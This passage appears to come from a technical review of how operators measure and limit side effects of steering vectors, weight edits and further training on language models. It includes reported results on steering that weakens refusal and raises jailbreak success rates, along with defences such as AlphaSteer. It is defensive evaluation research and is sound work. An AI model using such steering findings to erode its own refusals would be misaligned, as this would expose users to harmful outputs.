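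The finding still matters to operators even though the vectors were long. Korznikov and colleagues' judge counted incoherent answers as safe, so the 10 and 17% include only answers rated both coherent and harmful. The coherent range for some behaviours on Qwen also reached 0.8, which overlaps with the weakest random steering. Checking that a steered model still writes well therefore doesn't establish that it still refuses harmful requests.

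Korznikov and colleagues steered with 1,000 vectors from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into features such as "Python programming". Under identical conditions, these vectors raised compliance with harmful requests by 2 to 4 percentage points more than random vectors did. The most harmful ones represented harmless concepts. A vector that made the model comply with one harmful request often failed to do so on others, so a test with only a handful of requests could easily miss a harmful vector.

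### Similarity to the refusal direction

If the dangerous steering vectors were those that point away from the model's refusal direction, comparing a vector with that direction would be a quick safety check. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found that how similar a vector is to this direction does predict a loss of safety. Ong and colleagues found no such relation. If the check worked, vectors more similar to the refusal direction should have increased refusal more, but the correlations were slightly negative on all three models (−0.22, −0.13 and −0.11).

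With about 50 vectors per model, these estimates are imprecise. The 95% intervals extend up to 0.06, 0.15 and 0.19, which rules out a moderately strong positive relation on these prompts but not a weak one.

As with the random vectors, the two findings may differ because the studies measured different outcomes. A vector might make a model easier to jailbreak without changing how strictly it treats ambiguous requests, which is what Ong and colleagues scored. The range of similarities may also matter. When Siu and colleagues removed the refusal direction itself, two of the methods they tested raised compliance from almost none to more than half on Llama and Qwen. That large effect could coexist with a weak relation among vectors that overlap with refusal only slightly. Neither explanation has been tested directly across the two studies, so a low similarity score is not yet a reason to skip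 the test on harmful requests.

### Side effects of weight edits

Weight edits are meant to be more selective than steering. ROME, published in 2022, changes the weights of a single layer to replace a fact. MEMIT spreads the changes over several layers to insert thousands of facts at once. Early evaluations mainly tested whether the edited model gave the new answer, including to paraphrases, and whether its answers about neighbouring facts stayed the same.

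Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, pointed out that some other answers should change when one fact is edited. If an edit moves a company's headquarters from Paris to Rome, the model should also place it in Italy. The editing methods they tested often failed to make these related changes. This is the reverse of the side effects discussed so far, because an answer that should change stays the same. A rule that rewards unchanged answers would count this failure as a success, so the operator has to decide for each related fact whether it should change.

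Repeated edits caused a different kind of damage in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024), which used ROME and MEMIT to edit one fact after another. The models lost earlier edits and general abilities slowly at first, then abruptly. An operator who extrapolated from the first few edits would have expected the slow decline to continue. Comparison with a fixed older model is therefore especially important, and the operator needs to repeat it as edits accumulate.

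AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues presented in 2025, tries to prevent the damage through the choice of edit. Let W be the layer's weights and let the columns of K be the activations that reach the layer when the model processes facts worth preserving. If the edit Δ satisfies Δ·K = 0, then

(W + Δ)·K = W·K + Δ·K = W·K

so the layer's output for those facts stays exactly the same. In practice the method estimates K from a sample of text and meets the condition approximately. The equation protects whatever the sample represents. An activation that isn't a combination of the columns of K can still produce a different output.

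Short tests of the finished edit have the same weakness. *Beyond Update Counts* checks ten neighbouring prompts for each edited fact. If all ten answers survive, and the ten prompts are a random sample of the neighbouring prompts, the edit could still have damaged up to 26% of the others, at 95% confidence. Pooling over many edits gives a much better estimate of the average damage, but it doesn't show that any particular edit is safe.

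### Searching for effects that are on no list

Ong and colleagues' 67 behaviours and the 18 datasets in *SteeringSafety* are fixed lists. A longer list catches more side effects, but somebody has to think of every entry beforehand. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects* (2026) addresses unlisted side effects in models that have been edited, put through unlearning (training meant to remove particular knowledge) or distilled (trained on another model's outputs).

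Finding an effect is a separate task from validating it. To find one, an operator can give the incumbent and the candidate the same broad set of prompts and have a person or another language model look for systematic differences between the answers. If some of the prompts mention a rash, this could reveal that candidate B refers fewer people with a rash to a doctor, because that difference appears in the text of the answers.

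Some of the differences that a search finds will be due to chance, so the operator has to state each suspected difference precisely and test it on new prompts. Suppose a search produces 20 suspected differences, one of which is how often the two models recommend a doctor for a rash. To test it, the operator writes 600 new questions about rashes, both models answer all of them, and a clinician records which answers recommend a doctor.

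If the incumbent recommends a doctor in 70% of its answers and the candidate in 60%, the standard error of the difference is at most about 2.7 points. A 10-point gap would arise by chance in about one in 8,000 tests, a p-value of about 0.0001. That is well below 0.0025, the Bonferroni threshold for checking 20 suspicions.

A search that finds no side effects is harder to interpret than a clean result from a fixed list of tests, which puts an upper limit on how much worse each listed behaviour became. The search may have found nothing because there was no side effect, because the prompts never triggered it, or because the reader of the outputs overlooked it. The operator can estimate how often the search misses side effects by planting known ones in copies of the model and counting how many it finds, but the estimate applies only to side effects like the planted ones.

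## Experiments on language models: choosing interventions under a limit on harm

An operator who can measure some side effects still has to pick a steering coefficient that keeps them within the loss budget. Raj tested a procedure for this on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. He steered seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, up and down, which gave 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction.

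### Choosing a coefficient and freezing it

Raj split the questions about each behaviour into three parts. He built the steering vectors from one part, used another to choose the settings, and kept the third for a final check.

To choose a layer, he steered at every layer with c = −1 and c = 1 and found the layer where the results differed most. He then tried nine coefficients, from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5, at each of the nine layers around it, and kept the layer with the largest combined effect in the two directions. He didn't use the capability benchmarks to make this choice, so another layer might have given nearly the same effect with less damage.

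With the layer fixed, he measured how each coefficient changed accuracy on about 1,500 questions from each of MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. A coefficient qualified if the lower confidence bound on the change stayed within the budget on all three benchmarks. He chose the qualifying coefficient that changed the behaviour most, or c = 0 if no other qualified.

Raj then froze the setting and tested it on new questions. The setting passed if it still moved the behaviour in the intended direction, with a lower bound above zero, and if all three benchmarks were again within the budget. He did not replace settings that failed. Trying another coefficient after each failure would have made the holdout questions part of the search.

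| Loss budget | Combinations left unsteered | Combinations steered | Survived the final check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 32 | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 1 | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 0 | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The intended effects held up on the final test. Across all nonzero settings, steering raised the probability of the desired answer by an average of 0.125 during selection and 0.124 on the final test. Most failures came from exceeding the budget on the benchmarks. At the 1-point budget, 23 of 24 settings still changed the behaviour, but only 9 stayed within the budget. At 3 points, 48 of 55 still changed the behaviour and 44 stayed within the budget.

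A setting that lowers the model's score by 2.5 points on every benchmark has a good chance of surviving under a 5-point budget and almost none under a 1-point budget. The higher survival rates under the 3-point and 5-point budgets therefore don't mean that those settings are safer.

### Why settings that passed once failed again

Under a tight budget, even a setting that stays within it may need luck to pass. Suppose steering changes 3% of answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. With 1,500 questions, the standard error is then about 0.45 points, so a coefficient passes a 1-point budget on one benchmark only if its observed loss is below about 0.26 points. A coefficient that truly lowers accuracy by 0.6 points is within the budget but passes only about 23% of the time. If it passes, Raj's rule selects it over weaker coefficients because it changes the behaviour more. If it is then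 retested on new questions, its chance of passing is still about 23%.

Each direction had four nonzero coefficients to choose from, and testing several makes lucky passes more common. A setting also fails the second check if it fails on any of the three benchmarks.

That second check was also too small for a 1-point budget. If 3% of answers flip, a setting that doesn't reduce accuracy would pass all three holdout benchmarks only about a third of the time. About 8 of 24 such settings would pass, and Raj found 9. The low pass rate is therefore roughly what we would see if steering had done no damage. Raj warns that the low rate may partly reflect cautious bounds on limited data.

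This explanation works less well for the 3-point budget, because a harmless setting would almost always pass unless steering flipped a much larger share of answers. The 11 settings that failed on the benchmarks probably lost accuracy, though some may have lost less than 3 points.

The passes are easier to interpret than the failures because a setting that breaks the budget passes the holdout no more than about 5% of the time. If all 55 settings had broken the 3-point budget, we would expect at most about three to pass, but 44 did. Most of those 44 must therefore be within the budget on these three benchmarks.

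An operator who wants more settings to pass can use a larger holdout set, or choose a coefficient whose lower bound is well within the budget instead of the strongest one that qualifies.

### What the three benchmarks missed

Raj also tested the settings chosen under the 3-point budget on two measures that had not been used to choose them. On one of these, the GSM8K set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 10.2 points on average, more than three times the loss allowed on each protected benchmark.

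He used only 64 problems, so the result for any single setting is very uncertain. If steering flips a quarter of the answers, the 95% interval extends about 12 points in each direction. Only 14 of the 56 settings had an interval entirely below zero. The other 42 may still have lost a lot of accuracy, because a 10-point drop would often go undetected with so few problems. The average is more informative, but every setting was tested on the same 64 problems, so an unrepresentative set would distort all the results together. The average also includes settings that failed the holdout, and the loss among those that passed may be smaller.

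The other measure was perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting the next word of ordinary text. On Wikipedia articles, it rose by 6.6% on average and rose more with stronger steering (rank correlation 0.82).

Steering may reduce accuracy more on mathematics than on multiple-choice questions because the model has to write out a whole solution instead of choosing a single answer. If steering adds a 1% chance of a mistake at each of ten steps, it introduces mistakes into nearly 10% of solutions.

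When steered, Llama 3.1 also sometimes failed to finish free-text answers, a problem that a benchmark reading only a single letter can't detect. With the model steered away from refusing, 7 of 24 answers hadn't ended after 4,096 tokens. The same happened to 5 of 24 answers when Raj steered it towards hallucination.

The result for sycophancy was better. Steering against it lowered an AI judge's average score for free-text answers from 2.29 to 1.35 out of 4, so the effect carried over from multiple-choice questions. But it weakened on new subjects. Raj built separate vectors from questions about politics and about language research and tested each on the other subject. Vectors that clearly worked on their own subject typically kept a little under half of their effect on the other.

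### Leaving ordinary activations unchanged

Raj's procedure leaves the steering vector unchanged and limits how strongly the operator applies it. Other researchers change the intervention itself so that it does less damage at the same strength.

AlphaEdit does this for weights, by restricting an edit to directions that a sample of preserved facts doesn't use. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, apply the same idea to activations. Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every prompt. AlphaSteer calculates the added vector from the activation x:

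x′ = x + λ·M·x

Here λ sets the strength and M is a matrix. Let the columns of H be activations from a sample of harmless prompts. The method requires

M·H = 0

so that steering adds nothing to those prompts. To meet this condition, Sheng and colleagues find the directions in which the harmless activations have no component. They build a matrix P that keeps only the part of an activation along those directions, and set M = N·P. Because P·H = 0, the condition holds whatever N is.

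They then choose N so that the method adds the refusal vector to jailbreak prompts. If the columns of J are activations from such prompts, and every column of R is the refusal vector r, they minimise

‖N·P·J − R‖ + a·‖N·P‖

The second term keeps the matrix small, with a setting its weight, so that it doesn't fit the sample too closely.

Suppose activations have two dimensions, the sampled harmless ones all look like (5, 0) or (3, 0), and jailbreak ones look like (3, 1). P keeps only the second number, and N turns a 1 there into r. A harmless prompt at (4, 0) gets no steering, and a jailbreak gets the full refusal vector. But a harmless prompt of a kind missing from the sample might have the activation (5, 0.3) and would get 30% of the refusal vector.

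Real activations rarely leave any direction completely unused, so Sheng and colleagues treat the least-used directions as if they were unused. As a result, the intervention still slightly shifts the activations for harmless prompts.

On Qwen2.5-7B, the unsteered model refused 21% of jailbreak prompts on average over seven types of attack. Adding the refusal vector to every prompt raised this to 100% but lowered GSM8K accuracy from 96% to 1%. With AlphaSteer, the model refused 97% of jailbreak prompts and still scored 95% on GSM8K. It also answered 95.6% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared with 97.2% without steering. The results on Llama and Gemma were similar. The tables give no uncertainty intervals, so they don't establish that the losses were below 3 points.

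Sheng and colleagues also tested a method that switches steering on only when a prompt resembles known malicious ones. With this method, all three models scored 0% on both mathematics benchmarks. They think the method misclassified mathematics problems as malicious and made the models refuse them. A rule for when to steer can therefore severely reduce performance on a kind of prompt its designers didn't consider.

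AlphaSteer depends on a difference between the activations of jailbreaks and harmless prompts. Prompts that invite sycophancy may be harder to distinguish this way. A user who wants an honest opinion of a poem and one who hopes for praise can write almost the same prompt. If the two prompts also produce nearly the same activations, steering under the constraint has to affect both prompts or neither.

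### Weighing a disturbance by its direction

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, let steering change every prompt but look for the least disruptive change that achieves a given effect. Their method, COAST, minimises

(x′ − x)ᵀ·Σ·(x′ − x)

subject to two conditions. The new activation x′ must have the same length as x, and its cosine similarity to the steering vector must equal a chosen value.

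The matrix Σ sets the penalty for moving the activation x in each direction. Nguyen and colleagues estimate Σ by averaging x·xᵀ over activations from ordinary text, so the penalty is larger along directions that the model uses heavily. If Σ gives one direction a weight of 9 and another a weight of 1, a shift of 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.09 along the first and 0.01 along the second. COAST first rotates x straight towards the steering vector. From there it moves step by step among the activations that meet both conditions, each time in the direction that lowers the penalty fastest.

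They prove that an idealised version of this search, with infinitely small steps, finds the lowest possible cost. The proof covers only the cost formula, so experiments have to test how cost relates to the model's abilities. On Qwen2.5-14B, higher cost went with lower accuracy on all six benchmarks they tried, with correlations beyond −0.9. But those correlations compare settings of different strengths, and stronger steering both raises the cost and tends to lower accuracy, so a plain measure of distance might have correlated just as well.

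A comparison with simple rotation is a better test of whether Σ helps. Rotation also preserves the activation's length, but treats all directions as equally costly. Nguyen and colleagues steered four models to respond differently to harmful requests and averaged the results over many strengths:

| Model | Average accuracy, simple rotation | Average accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.95% | 65.70% |
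| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.10% | 60.43% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.41% | 71.39% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71.88% | 72.17% |

The differences were at most about a third of a point, on benchmarks with 100 questions each. The steering effect was also similar, with COAST ahead by about two percentage points at best and slightly behind on Qwen. But COAST was up to 20 points more accurate than ordinary vector addition when both had the same steering effect. Most of that advantage seems to come from preserving the activation's length, which simple rotation also does.

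Trying COAST adds little running time, since it slowed the models by only 0.9 to 4%. But it minimises damage without guaranteeing that the damage stays below a set limit. If the operator demands a large enough change, even the least disruptive option may exceed that limit.

### Removing the part of a vector that weakens refusal

Steering towards one behaviour can make a model easier to jailbreak. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, try to remove the part of the steering vector that causes this. If u is a direction of length 1, the corrected vector is

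v* = v − (u·v)·u

Li and Kasneci learn u through optimisation rather than using the obvious choice, the model's known refusal direction. The optimisation has three aims. On harmful prompts, the steered model should be at least as likely to refuse as the unsteered one. On prompts that call for the steered behaviour, its answers should stay close to those produced by the original vector. On harmless prompts, it should refuse no more often than the unsteered model.

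The first aim is the objective and the other two are constraints:

minimise S(u) subject to E(u) ≤ ε_e and F(u) ≤ 0

S measures how much refusal the model has lost on harmful prompts, and F how much it has gained on harmless ones. Both use the probabilities of words that typically begin a refusal, such as "cannot". E is the KL divergence between answers under the corrected and the original vector. The algorithm minimises

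S + λ_e·(E − ε_e) + λ_f·F

and adjusts the two weights as it goes, raising each one while its constraint is violated and lowering it, though never below zero, once the constraint is met.

Li and Kasneci steered three models towards corrigibility (accepting correction), power-seeking and self-awareness, then attacked them with seven kinds of harmful prompt. The table shows the average percentage of attacks that succeeded.

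| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

Removing the known refusal direction undid less than half of the damage on every model, and only 1.4 of 10.5 points on Qwen2.5-7B. Overlap with that direction therefore can't be the main cause of the damage on Qwen2.5-7B, which is another reason not to treat low similarity to the direction as a sign of safety.

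The learned correction also worked on three types of attack that Li and Kasneci had left out of training. Across all the attacks and strengths they tested, the corrected vectors raised the attack success rate by at most 4.6 points over the unsteered model. On average, the corrected vectors kept between 88% (Qwen2.5-14B) and 113% (Llama) of the intended effect.

The constraints were essential. On Llama, the original corrigibility vector raised the behaviour score by 1.68 on a ten-point scale, and the corrected one raised it by 1.75. Without the constraint on the effect, the score fell by 1.34. Without either constraint, the model's refusal rate on harmless requests rose by 50 percentage points. The harmful and useful parts of a vector can be separated, but an algorithm that optimizes only for safety will remove both.

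Li and Kasneci acknowledge that the optimisation doesn't guarantee that the final vector meets the constraints exactly. They also chose ε_e by trying values until safety was close to its original level and the effect remained, which is a reasonable way to tune a method but doesn't fix a loss budget in advance. As with AlphaSteer and COAST, an operator would still need to test the candidate on a holdout.

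### Deciding case by case whether to steer

An intervention that helps on average can still harm particular cases, so another approach is to intervene only where it is likely to help. Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026), in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, built a gate that does this for robots. A VLA, or vision-language-action model, turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They steer the model by rewording the instruction as the robot works, without directly editing the model's activations or weights. The rewording sometimes makes a robot fail at a task it could otherwise have done.

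A trained predictor uses the first image and the task to estimate how much rewording the instruction would change the success rate. The robot gets the new wording only if the estimate reaches a threshold q. Otherwise it gets the original instruction, which serves as the incumbent.

Conformal prediction, a way of setting thresholds from the ranks of past scores, determines q. Jeong and colleagues collect calibration cases, keep the m cases in which rewording lowered the success rate, and sort their predictions from lowest to highest. The threshold is the prediction at position

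k = ⌈(m + 1)·(1 − α)⌉

where α is the permitted error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 harmful cases and α = 10%, k is 18. A new harmful case is equally likely to fall at any of the 20 places among the old ones. It gets past the gate only if it lands in one of the top two, which has a probability of 10%. With fewer than nine harmful cases, k is larger than m, and the rule never steers.

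The proof doesn't assume the predictor is good. A poor predictor makes the gate block most of the helpful steering, but the guarantee on the error rate still holds. The proof does assume that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases.

In simulation, a simple gate, which allowed steering whenever the predicted change was zero or better, let through 38.9% of the harmful cases. The conformal threshold reduced this to 9.3%, just under the permitted 10%, while the share of other cases let through fell only from 70.2% to 67.8%. Overall task success was 70.9% with no gate, 75.0% with the simple gate and 76.0% with the conformal one. On a real robot arm, the conformal threshold reduced the harmful cases let through from 61.1% to 2.2%. Jeong and colleagues had collected calibration examples for each combination of changed scenes and instructions, so these results don't show how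 the gate would handle an entirely new kind of change.

The guarantee limits how many of the harmful cases get steered. An operator may assume that it also limits how much of the permitted steering is harmful, but that depends on how common harmful cases are. If a fraction h of all cases are harmful, and the gate lets through a fraction F of those and T of the rest, then

share of permitted steering that is harmful = h·F / (h·F + (1 − h)·T)

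The published rates imply that about 43.5% of the simulated cases were harmful, so about 9.6% of the steering the gate permitted did harm. If 90% of cases had been harmful, the same gate would still have met its guarantee, but about 55% of the steering it permitted would have done harm.

A chat operator could use the guarantee to limit total harm. Suppose steering would make the answer worse in 2% of conversations. A gate with α = 10% lets through at most a tenth of those on average, so steering would make the answer worse in at most 0.2% of all conversations on average. To calibrate the gate, the operator would need examples of answers that steering had made worse, so somebody would have to recognise the harm in each one.

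### Training under a pessimistic limit

Further training changes the model for everyone, whereas operators can switch steering off for a single prompt. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) add an acceptance test to further training in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. Their method, HC-RLHF, follows the Seldonian design of Thomas and colleagues.

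The method starts from people's comparisons of pairs of answers. Some comparisons record which answer is more helpful, and others which is more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues train a reward model on the first set and a cost model on the second. They then train the language model to earn a high reward while keeping

average cost + K·(standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ

where τ is the cost limit and K depends on the confidence level and the amount of data. The extra term makes the training limit stricter than the real one.

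The language model then answers a separate set of prompts, and the method accepts the model only if the upper confidence bound on its average harm score is at most τ. Otherwise, the operator can keep the incumbent.

Training has to be pessimistic because a model that only just meets the limit will almost always fail the test. Suppose the error rate is 5%, the costs have a standard deviation of 2 and the test uses 1,000 prompts. The bound is then about 0.10 above the observed average. A model whose true average cost equals the limit passes 5% of the time. It passes about half the time if its true cost is 0.10 below the limit, and about 95% of the time if it is 0.21 below. Chittepu and colleagues also widen the training margin because training checks the cost repeatedly on the same data, which can make the model look safer on that data than it is.

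In experiments on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, HC-RLHF reportedly produced safe models with high probability and could make them both more helpful and less harmful than earlier methods did.

"Safe" here means that the average score from the cost model is low enough. If the cost model gives too low a score to a type of harm, such as false reassurance about a rash, training can push the language model towards that harm, and the test won't detect this because it uses the same cost model.

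The cost limit itself needs a reference point. The cost model learns only from comparisons, through the formula

P(answer A is the more harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^(C(B) − C(A)))

Adding 5 to every cost leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a cost of zero has no fixed meaning. An operator could set τ to the incumbent's average cost on similar prompts or, better, test the difference between the candidate's and the incumbent's costs on the same prompts. Either way, the operator would be testing whether the candidate is more harmful than the model it would replace, at least as measured by the cost model.

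### Searching without a safe set

Raj could test every value on his grid because he had only one coefficient, but testing every combination of several coefficients quickly becomes impractical. *Steer2Adapt* searches over steering coefficients with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose each new trial, and makes 400 evaluations. SafeOpt chooses its trials in a similar way, but *Steer2Adapt* has no safe set to restrict its trials, so it can try a harmful combination.

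When the search runs on a copy of the model, the greater risk is overestimating the best result. With a standard error of 0.58 points, the best of 400 equally accurate candidates would score about 1.7 points above the rest by chance, compared with 1.1 points for the best of 20. A search of 400 candidates therefore needs a separate holdout even more than Raj's grid did.

No published study appears to have used SafeOpt or a similar algorithm to choose steering coefficients or weight edits. The evidence that such algorithms avoid harmful trials still comes from simulations and from tests on machines and patients.

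Researchers could easily test whether the approach suits language models. They could measure a copy's accuracy at every coefficient on a fine grid, then run SafeOpt as if each trial affected real users, and count how often it tried a coefficient that was over budget according to the full measurements. Repeating this for many behaviours and models would show how often hand-set multipliers and guessed slope limits lead to violations. These experiments would test the algorithm only on outcomes that a copy can reproduce.

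## Audits on traffic, staged releases and updates that went wrong

Running a candidate model on real user requests can reveal changes that benchmarks miss. In a shadow test, the candidate and the deployed model answer the same requests, but users see only the deployed model's answers. The operator can count how often the two models disagree without deciding which answer is right.

A useful update is supposed to change some answers, so a simple count of changed answers includes both intended changes and side effects. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) separates the two by having the developer declare in advance which requests the update may affect.

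### Declaring where an update may act

Before training, the developer writes a rule that picks out the requests the update is meant to affect, such as all medical questions. These requests are the *declared change envelope*. The developer then publishes a hash of the rule, a short code computed from its text that would no longer match if the rule were altered. Without this commitment, a developer could wait to see what changed and then define the envelope to include it.

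After training, the operator measures the *leakage*, which is the share of requests outside the envelope on which the candidate makes a different decision:

λ = P(decision changes | request is outside the envelope)

Changes outside the envelope count as leakage even when they are improvements. The audit shows where an update changed the model's behaviour, but the operator still needs labelled tests to find out whether the changes are good.

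A limit on all disagreement would not work here. If m is the share of requests inside the envelope and λ_in is the share of those on which the decision changes, then

total disagreement = m·λ_in + (1 − m)·λ

One of Usama and Qadir's updates taught a model to file science and technology news under business. News questions made up 8.9% of the traffic, and the update changed 23.7% of the decisions on them. These intended changes alone amounted to 2.1% of all decisions, so a 2% limit on disagreement across all traffic would have rejected the update even with no leakage.

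Regulators already accept some changes that developers declare beforehand. Usama and Qadir describe two such rules. The EU AI Act requires no new assessment of changes that a system makes by learning if the developer specified them in the initial conformity assessment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices specify future modifications in a "predetermined change control plan". Both rules presuppose evidence that an update stayed within its declared scope, and Usama and Qadir know of no earlier method that provides it for language models.

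### A bound that holds however often the operator checks

Suppose the operator has audited t requests outside the envelope and found S changed decisions. The method rules out a leakage rate p once

P(exactly S changes in t requests, if the leakage is p) ≤ δ/(t + 1)

The upper bound on leakage is the highest rate that the data have not yet ruled out. With 20 changes in 1,000 requests and δ = 5%, the bound is about 4.2%, so the update qualifies for a certificate at a limit of 5% but not at 2%.

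The formula comes from an imaginary bet. A gambler starts with one dollar and, with each request, bets that the leakage rate is not p. If the rate is p, the bets are fair, and the probability that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/δ dollars (20 dollars here) is at most δ. The inequality above holds exactly when the money has reached that amount. Because the probability limit applies to the whole audit, the operator can check continuously and stop at any time, which makes the bound *anytime-valid*.

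Ordinary confidence bounds are unreliable when testers check them repeatedly and stop at the first favorable result. In simulations, Usama and Qadir recomputed an ordinary bound after every five requests and stopped as soon as it fell below a 2% leakage limit. They wrongly certified 33% of updates whose leakage was exactly at the limit, compared with 0.05% when they used the anytime-valid bound.

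An update with no leakage needs 451 requests to be certified at a 2% limit. Any valid procedure would need at least about 149. Most of the extra requests are needed because the test's bound holds for every possible limit at once. If the developer fixes the limit beforehand, a variant of the test needs 172.

### How far narrow updates reach

Usama and Qadir assembled their traffic from 34,136 existing multiple-choice and classification test questions, not from live users' requests. The questions cover eleven areas, including medicine, law, science and news. A model's decision is the option letter to which it assigns the highest probability, so a program can compare decisions automatically.

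They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on medical questions, on legal questions and on the rule about science news. All three updates used LoRA, a low-compute form of further training that adjusts a small set of added weights. Only about 7–36% of the changed decisions were inside the declared envelopes. For the news rule, the share was 9.7% on Qwen and 7.6% on Llama. News made up 8.9% of the traffic, so these shares are about what we would expect if the update had changed decisions regardless of topic.

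The news questions always listed their options in the same order, with business as C and science as D, and the models partly learned to prefer the letter C. More than 80% of the changes outside the envelope were switches to C. When Usama and Qadir shuffled the options during training, leakage on Qwen fell from 21.8% to 7.9%.

Average accuracy would not have revealed the medical update's leakage into other subjects. On Qwen, accuracy outside medicine rose by 1.1 points, but 7.7% of decisions switched between right and wrong. About 3.3% therefore went from right to wrong and 4.4% from wrong to right.

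Leakage closely followed the KL divergence between candidate and incumbent on requests outside the envelope. Across 256 variants, which covered six models and several kinds of training, the rank correlation was 0.94. But divergence alone doesn't determine leakage, because close decisions flip more easily. If the probabilities of the incumbent's two leading options differ by g, the decision can change only where

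KL ≥ g²/2

A gap of 0.4 requires a divergence of at least 0.08, and a gap of 0.02 requires only 0.0002. Variants with an average divergence between 0.01 and 0.03 leaked between 1.4% and 5.2%. An operator with a 5% limit can therefore use the divergence to screen candidates but still has to audit them.

### Training the candidate to match the incumbent elsewhere

The usual ways of making an update gentler worked poorly for the news rule. One is to penalise divergence from the incumbent on the update's own training prompts. A mild penalty kept the intended change but left leakage at about 4.5% on Qwen, too close to the 5% limit for a certificate, and 7.5% on Llama. A penalty ten times as strong reduced leakage enough for a certificate but removed nearly all of the intended change, because it held the model back on the same prompts where it was supposed to change. On Qwen, the share of science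 articles filed under business rose by 2.4 points instead of 83.

Anchoring applies the penalty to ordinary prompts from the rest of the traffic:

training loss = task loss + β·(average KL divergence from the incumbent on those prompts)

These prompts need no labels because the target is the incumbent model's own output. The table compares ordinary training with anchoring at β = 1. The gain is measured as accuracy for the medical and legal updates, and as the share of science articles filed under business for the news rule.

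| Model and update | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, anchored | Gain in points, ordinary | Gain in points, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 9.9% | 3.3% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Qwen, legal | 9.5% | 2.2% | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| Qwen, news rule | 21.8% | 1.6% | 82.7 | 84.3 |
| Llama, medical | 15.9% | 5.2% | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Llama, legal | 15.6% | 3.1% | 8.8 | 11.7 |
| Llama, news rule | 30.5% | 2.7% | 83.1 | 83.9 |

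None of the ordinary updates was certified at 5%. With anchoring, all six were certified after 200 to 1,750 unlabelled requests, though some needed a larger β than in the table. All six were certified again when Usama and Qadir retrained them and audited them on nearly 12,000 questions set aside during development.

Anchoring can reduce the intended gain. On a larger set of 6,277 medical questions, Qwen gained 2.8 points with ordinary training and between 1.5 and 2.2 with anchoring. The anchoring prompts also have to be in the same format as the traffic. Matching the incumbent on general chat text left leakage between 8.4% and 30%. On a third model, Mistral-7B, even anchored updates usually failed certification at 5%.

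An operator can also avoid leakage by sending only requests inside the envelope to the updated model, much as conditional steering applies only to certain prompts. Usama and Qadir tried this, using another language model to sort the requests. The sorter identified only 63–77% of the requests that belonged inside the envelope, so the operator would lose 10–25% of the intended change.

Small leaks can also build up over several updates. After four ordinary updates in a row, Qwen's decisions outside all the declared envelopes had changed on 19.0% of requests and Llama's on 41.1%. With anchoring, the figures were 4.3% and 5.8%.

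### Where these certificates stop

Leakage is an average, so it can be low even when an update badly damages a small group of requests. One update replaced 400 facts with false ones. With anchoring, its leakage on Qwen was only 5.3%, yet it changed about 90% of the decisions about neighbouring facts. Candidate B, which gives worse advice about rashes, could also pass unless the operator audits questions about them separately.

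On open-ended chat, neither the updates nor the unchanged incumbent received a certificate. Servers process requests in batches, and changing the batch size slightly changes the rounding in the model's calculations. Over a long answer, one changed word can lead to different content. When Usama and Qadir reran the incumbent with a different batch size, a judge model classified 21.4% of Qwen's answers and 11.4% of Llama's as different in substance.

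Ordinary updates raised these figures to between 40% and 51%, and anchored ones to between 23% and 36%. Anchoring therefore seems to help with chat too, but a limit of 5% or 10% cannot be met when the model's own answers disagree that often. The exact percentages are uncertain because the researchers did not measure the judge's error rate against human labels. The prompts came from a public dataset and included only the first message of each conversation, so the audit could not detect changes that develop over a long exchange.

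This gap is serious for an operator whose users ask for help with letters and health worries. The operator could partly address it by auditing decisions that a program or reviewer can extract from a long answer, such as whether the answer recommends seeing a doctor. The operator would first have to measure how often that decision changes when the current model answers the same prompt twice.

### Labelling only the disagreements

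An audit without labels can also certify a limit on how much worse a candidate is. As noted earlier, requests on which both models give the same answer don't need labels. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) builds a method called DISCERN on this fact. If the two models disagree on less than 1% of requests, accuracy can't have fallen by more than 1 percentage point.

When the models disagree more often, DISCERN labels a random sample of the disagreements and weights the results to represent the rest. If the operator labels a quarter of them, each result counts four times. The guarantee holds only if the choice of what to label doesn't depend on the outcome. If the operator picks conversations to label because users complained, the sample will contain too many bad outcomes.

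With a 1-point budget, 56% of the audits of harmless updates needed no labels. When the disagreement rate was too high to avoid labelling, the median audit needed 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when Balachandran labelled every request in turn. DISCERN raised an alarm within 5,000 requests in 651 of the 660 tests where the candidate had lost at least 2 points.

Most of the models were small classifiers, and the harmless updates typically changed at most 0.05% of their decisions. The six ordinary LoRA updates in Usama and Qadir's table each changed more than 10% of decisions, so all six would have needed labels. DISCERN's guarantees also don't cover open-ended answers scored by a judge.

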